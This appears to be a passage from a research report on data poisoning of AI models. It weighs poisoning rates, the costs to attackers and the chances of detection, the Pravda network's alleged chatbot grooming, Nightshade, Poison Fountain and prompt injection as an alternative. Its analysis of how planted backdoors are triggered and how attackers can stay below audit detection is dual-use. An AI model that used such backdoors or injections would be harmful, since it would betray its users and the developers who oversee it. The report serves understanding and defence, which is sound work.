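If all of these claims hold, an attacker will plant only about as many documents as the backdoor needs. Some of the claims have much better evidence than others.

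There is good evidence that outsiders can poison only a small share of training data, at least for English text. If Graf and colleagues are right that a planted comment has a 0.13% chance of inclusion, trying to plant comments on a million random pages would add about 1,300 documents to the training set, equal to 0.00004% of the web documents in Olmo 3's final mixture. The share is also small for large operations. Pravda, a Russian propaganda network that publishes millions of articles a year, had about 40,000 English pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, according to DFRLab. Even if all of them had been in a single monthly crawl of two billion pages, they would have made up only 0.002% of it.

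A state can supply a larger share of the training data in its own language. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* reports that such media matched 2.1% of the documents examined in one of the web collections that make up CulturaX, a public multilingual training set.

The claim that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data has good support for simple backdoors, such as the gibberish trigger. The support is weaker for harmful behaviour, because stealing credentials took far more examples and the agent experiments suggest that clean text may dilute the poison. The claim is probably wrong for general damage to a model, since Halder and colleagues found that such damage depends on the poisoning rate.

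Doubling the training set halves the share made up by a fixed number of poisoned documents. This matters to an attacker only if the same number still works in the larger set, which remains in doubt for harmful behaviour. Filtering can raise the share. One set of filters that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested would more than triple the share of a poisoning service's text, because it discarded ordinary web pages more often than the service's text.

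Avoiding detection in an audit is a better reason to keep the poisoning rate low than preserving accuracy on clean inputs. If someone reads a million documents chosen at random from a corpus of a billion, the chance of finding at least one poisoned document rises from 22% to 92% when the attacker plants 2,500 instead of 250. A backdoor leaves the network's behavior on most ordinary inputs unchanged even when poison is common. The dishonest trainer in BadNets could poison 10% of the digit images and still deliver an accurate network.

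The target behaviour also affects the risk of discovery. Nolan quotes an expert who says it is fairly easy to notice when a model stops responding, but harder when it only becomes less helpful. The expert's example was a model that is less helpful to certain groups of people, which it identifies from their language or interests.

Cost is the reason for low poisoning rates with the weakest evidence. Expired domains with about 40,800 images in LAION-400M cost $60, and a program can post comments for almost nothing. As an attacker adds more poison, the risk that a moderator or researcher notices the pattern probably rises faster than the expense. Anthropic points out that anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page bigger, but one long page might not work as well as many short ones, because poison was less efficient when it was concentrated in dense batches.

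Poisoning rates on the web are therefore low mostly because attackers have limited access and training sets are very large. Attackers who want to stay hidden also have a reason not to plant much more than they need.

### Attackers who can still use high rates

None of this applies to attackers who control the whole training process. The table compares four kinds of attacker, using rates from experiments and from the estimates above.

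| Attacker | Access | Attainable poisoning rate | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside trainer | All the training data, the settings and the parameters | Any; 10% to 50% in BadNets | The customer's accuracy test |
| Publisher of a downloadable model | The parameters and any data the publisher trains on | Any; about half in the trojaning attack | Users must choose the model, and may train it further |
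| Data contractor | Part of the post-training data | Up to the share they supply; about 2% in the James Bond experiment | The developer's checks |
| Web contributor | Text or images on some public pages | 0.01% of an image dataset through expired domains; about 0.00004% of web documents through comments on a million random pages | Filters, moderators and chance |

The 2017 BadNets threat model still describes outside trainers and model publishers well. Nobody else sees their training data, so they can use as much poison as the backdoor needs and check that it works before they hand over the model. Defences such as Neural Cleanse, which look for a strongly learned backdoor in a finished model, suit this threat better than they suit text planted on the web.

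Data contractors contribute to post-training sets, which are small, so a modest number of poisoned examples makes up a much larger share than it would in pretraining data. For example, 250 poisoned examples would be 0.17% of the agent study's fine-tuning set. Contractors also know that their work is likely to be used, while web contributors can't be sure theirs will be. But contractors have more to fear from discovery, because developers often check this data by hand and may have a contract and a name on file.

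### Planting text without feedback

People who post text on the web usually can't tell whether it reached a training set. Anyone can search a public dataset, but companies rarely release the data behind commercial models. Attackers could try the trigger on a finished model, but if it failed, they wouldn't know whether filters had removed the text, post-training had suppressed the backdoor, or they had planted too few documents.

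This uncertainty gives attackers a reason to plant more than the minimum. Suppose that 250 documents are enough and each page has a 0.13% chance of inclusion. An attacker who plants 190,000 pages would get about 250 included on average, so roughly half of such attacks would fall short. Planting about 213,000 isn't much more work and, if pages are included independently, would give a 95% chance of success.

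But an attacker doesn't know the inclusion probability, and survival can differ 500-fold between filtering processes, as it did for the poisoning service's text. An attacker who wanted enough documents to pass even the strictest filter would have to plant hundreds of times as many as a lenient filter would require, and would be much easier to notice. Even if a lenient filter then let in 500 times the necessary 250 documents, they would make up only about 0.0035% of the smaller Olmo 3 model's pretraining tokens, assuming the document length from the gibberish experiment.

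The wait can also be long. Olmo 3 came out in 2025 and used Wikipedia text from March 2023 or earlier. A patient attacker might accept that, but many people who want to influence chatbots have deadlines. In *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, the journalists Baker and Bengani (2026) describe leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions for spreading disinformation. One proposal, for a fake reference site about Armenia, is dated 14 April 2026, less than two months before the country's election. A site that new could influence search results before the vote, but it could hardly affect the pretraining of a model that voters would use. The agency also counts how many people view its stories, a measure of success that poisoned training data can't provide.

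### Weak effects and easier methods

At the lowest rates, attackers may gain little. When Graf and colleagues poisoned 0.001% of the pretraining tokens to favour one brand over another, a bias of 1.5 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on model size, remained after fine-tuning.

Even a poisoning rate of 0.001% is hard to reach for an attacker who can only post comments. In the smaller Olmo 3 model's pretraining data, it comes to 59 million tokens, or about 1.2 million comments of 50 tokens each. At the estimated inclusion probability, the attacker would have to try to post on about 900 million pages. If the number of comments matters rather than their share, the attacker needs fewer. The largest model in the experiment was trained on about 520,000 poisoned tokens, which corresponds to 10,000 comments. The attacker would still have to try eight million pages to move a preference by 2.3 points.

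Harmful actions are no easier to teach. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, an agent trained on data that included 2,500 poisoned documents ran the attacker's command in 0.07% of attempts. Teaching a model to produce gibberish takes far fewer documents but has fewer uses. Anthropic suggests that someone could put the trigger on particular websites so that models become unusable when they retrieve those pages. Site owners who want to keep models away can more simply block AI crawlers, as more than a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had chosen to do by July 2025, according to Zhang, Jiang and colleagues.

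Prompt injection may be a better choice than poisoning for attackers who can put text in front of a model while it is in use. A planted trigger requires the same access, because the model has to read the trigger somewhere. The attacker could put malicious instructions there instead, test them on the real product and revise them the same day. The news site ExecutiveGov mentions an experiment in which such an injection made ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account.

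A backdoor would have an advantage if developers became good at blocking injections, since a meaningless string contains no instruction for a filter to detect. It would also help an attacker who can't reach the model's input, if users type the trigger themselves. In the agent study, the kind of trigger that users type worked far more often than the planted one, though with about 500,000 poisoned documents.

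For propaganda or advertising, influencing search results is usually quicker than poisoning training data. Many chatbots look up web pages before they answer, which is called retrieval. The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a technology journalist who posted an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating reporters on a personal website, with the journalist in first place. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. Schneier's post is titled *Poisoning AI Training Data*, but the chatbots almost certainly found the ranking through retrieval, because developers don't retrain and release their models that fast.

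Miller's *AI Manipulation* reports that more than 50 companies already help clients get their content into chatbots' answers, in a market worth about $1 billion in 2025. Retrieved content doesn't change the model, so its effect can end when the page disappears or the chatbot's operator blocks the site. Poisoned training data has no such simple remedy, which is its main attraction for someone willing to wait.

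### The Pravda network

The best-known alleged case of poisoning involves the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network, which is unrelated to the newspaper Pravda, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*.

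In February 2025, a research group called the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, a practice it called "LLM grooming". The group's researchers described this purpose only as a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

A month later, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network and reported that they repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) presented the test as building on the earlier warning. Around the same time, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) showed that Wikipedia articles, user-written notes on X and popular chatbots cited the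 network's sites.

Accounts of these audits often fail to distinguish training from retrieval. The Alliance for Securing Democracy wrote that the material ends up in the training data of major chatbots. NewsGuard, in a statement quoted by Meduza (2025), instead accused the network of infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data". A chatbot that links to an article most likely found it by searching, so citations are evidence of retrieval rather than of anything stored in the parameters.

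*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) questioned whether there was much manipulation. Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. They then put 13 questions to four chatbots, four times in each of two cities, and got 416 answers.

Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers, or 8%, and just four of these used the site to support the claim. The citations appeared only in answers to narrow questions that closely matched the network's own stories, not in answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. When a chatbot searches for such a subject, it may find only propaganda.

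Their reasoning doesn't rule out deliberate seeding. They argue that successful grooming would produce citations in response to all kinds of questions, but a network that set out to fill data voids would produce the pattern they found. They acknowledge that people can create such voids on purpose, and Lawfare argues that both gaps in coverage and deliberate seeding play a part. The test also used only 13 questions, and repeating them 32 times doesn't add subjects to the sample.

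Data voids remain a problem in newer models. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the disinformation monitoring group GDI, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and the French model Mistral Large on subjects that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream outlets ignore. About 70% of each model's 128 answers repeated a contested or false claim. This can't be compared directly with the 5% from Alyukov and colleagues, because GDI asked only about data voids and included answers that repeated a claim and then questioned it. By GDI's figures, Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all answers and Mistral in about 34%.

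One question was about a village that Russia claimed to have captured in July 2026. Mistral sometimes confirmed the capture and gave the current date as August 2026, so the claim must have come from a search. GDI also hid 191 known propaganda sites from Claude's search. Those sites almost vanished from the results, but Claude agreed with the claims about as often as before, perhaps because other sites repeated them. The comparison covered only 34 pairs of answers.

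Results vary with the questions and the language. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the German broadcaster NDR found chatbots cited Pravda in only two of 30 queries, even though the network's German site had published more than 800,000 articles in three years.

The network could still affect models through their training data. DFRLab found 37 of the network's English articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and a thousand times as many a year later. It could not test whether any model had learned from them, because most of the articles are newer than the training data of Llama 3.1 405B, the model it used for such tests. DFRLab expects the articles to skew future models. The brand experiment suggests that the effect would be small at such a low rate, at least on subjects that other sources also cover.

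Even if a model did learn from these articles, this would be poisoning without a trigger. The network's operators want everyone who asks about a subject to get their version, so they have no use for a secret phrase. Some training sets may contain far more than 250 of the network's articles, but unlike the gibberish documents, the articles don't all teach one simple rule, and on many subjects other text contradicts them.

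Other Russian operations seem to have similar aims. Baker and Bengani report that the Social Design Agency's leaked plans for Germany mention 200,000 web pages it had already created and a target of "training" six AI platforms a month. The documents don't describe what this training would involve, and they aren't evidence that it had any effect. A former US official told the journalists that models in smaller languages might be at greater risk, because developers may have too few specialists who can read those languages and keep manipulative sources out of the training data.

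Euronews (2026) reported on another front organisation, which poses as a human rights group. In another study of retrieval, researchers at the British think tank Demos tested how five models handled 50 narratives from the group's articles.

### Nightshade

Artists have also tried to poison AI models, with different motives. Nightshade, a free program from the University of Chicago, alters an image so that it looks almost the same to people but misleads an image generator trained on it. Artnet News reported that people downloaded the program more than 250,000 times within five days of its release in January 2024.

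*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that takes advantage of how training data are distributed. An image generator may learn from billions of pictures, but only a small fraction of them show any particular subject, so an attacker who targets one subject needs to compete only with the other images of it. The paper notes that earlier attacks seemed to require poisoning close to 20% of the training set. With Nightshade, fewer than 100 poisoned images could spoil the response of the generator Stable Diffusion XL to a given prompt. The face-recognition attack of 2017 relied on the same principle, since the poisoned images were rare in the dataset but common among those labeled with the target person's name.

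Nightshade resembles a backdoor in that the model misbehaves only when a prompt mentions a certain subject, which acts somewhat like a trigger. But the subject is an ordinary word that many users type, and the artists want those users to get bad pictures. The behaviour is not secret, so Nightshade is better described as targeted poisoning. Publicity may even help the artists, since developers who fear poisoned images might stop taking art without permission.

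The number of downloads indicates interest, but not how many altered images reached a training set or whether they harmed a commercial model. Developers can also defend themselves with a program, described in TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025), that detects and removes the changes automatically. Its creators say that Nightshade and similar tools offer "only a false sense of protection". A developer can apply a new cleaning method to the whole collection at any time, including copied pictures that artists can no longer update.

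### Campaigns against AI training

Poison Fountain, a campaign that started around the beginning of 2026, asks website owners to pass poisoned text and code to AI crawlers. According to Futurism, its members say on their website that they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which they consider a threat to humanity. An anonymous source told The Register, a technology news site, that some members work for major US AI companies.

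SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* describes how the campaign was encouraged by research showing that small amounts of poison can be effective. But the constant-count experiments all taught a model one specific response to a trigger. Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general, using many different mistakes that have no trigger and follow no single rule. The poisoning rate matters for this kind of damage.

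Its rate appears to be very low. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found only 14 of its documents in six monthly crawls from the first half of 2026, or about one in a billion pages. All 14 came from the developer's own feed, and the one independent site the researchers checked had no record in Common Crawl. They looked only at addresses that people had disclosed online, so they would have missed website owners who take part without saying so. Most of the other poisoned pages they found came from a crawler trap, which is meant mainly to waste a crawler's time rather than to corrupt a model.

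Few opponents of AI seem to be poisoning data. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched 931,640 Reddit posts and found 3,312 that described or discussed some action against AI, such as altering images or blocking crawlers. Only 151 of these (4.6%) concerned data poisoning, though that category excluded most posts about Nightshade. The developer of Poison Fountain had written more than half of the posts in the forum devoted to it. Across the forums in the study, posters in 11 threads asserted that the output of tools like Poison Fountain would get past the filters on training data, while posters in 16 expected the filters to remove it.

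TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* makes a similar point about commercial chatbots, whose developers filter their data heavily. It suggests that specialised models in hospitals, banks or government agencies are at greater risk, because they often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks. A given amount of poison would make up a larger share of a small dataset, so general damage to the model would be easier. But those datasets often come from private records, which attackers can't poison by publishing web pages.

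### Backdoors in deployed models

None of these cases is a confirmed backdoor that a deployed model learned from web data. The Pravda audits mostly measured retrieval, while Nightshade and Poison Fountain are attempts at poisoning without a secret trigger. Carlini and colleagues also found nothing malicious when they looked for past attacks through expired domains, but they checked only two image datasets.

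It is hard to estimate how often poisoning of any kind happens. In *Data poisoning*, the security company Vectra AI reports finding no figure in any of the surveys and analysts' reports it checked. It also mentions malware that researchers discovered in May 2026 in the top trending model repository on Hugging Face. The malware shows that attackers are willing to attack through model downloads, but it is not a learned backdoor.

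The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded. A backdoor does nothing until someone uses its trigger, and a user who saw one strange answer would probably take it for an ordinary mistake. To confirm an attack, investigators would need to know the trigger, find the documents that planted it and show that a model trained without them behaves normally. For most commercial models, only the developer has the data to do this. Outsiders could search the training data of an open model such as Olmo 3 if they already suspected a particular trigger.
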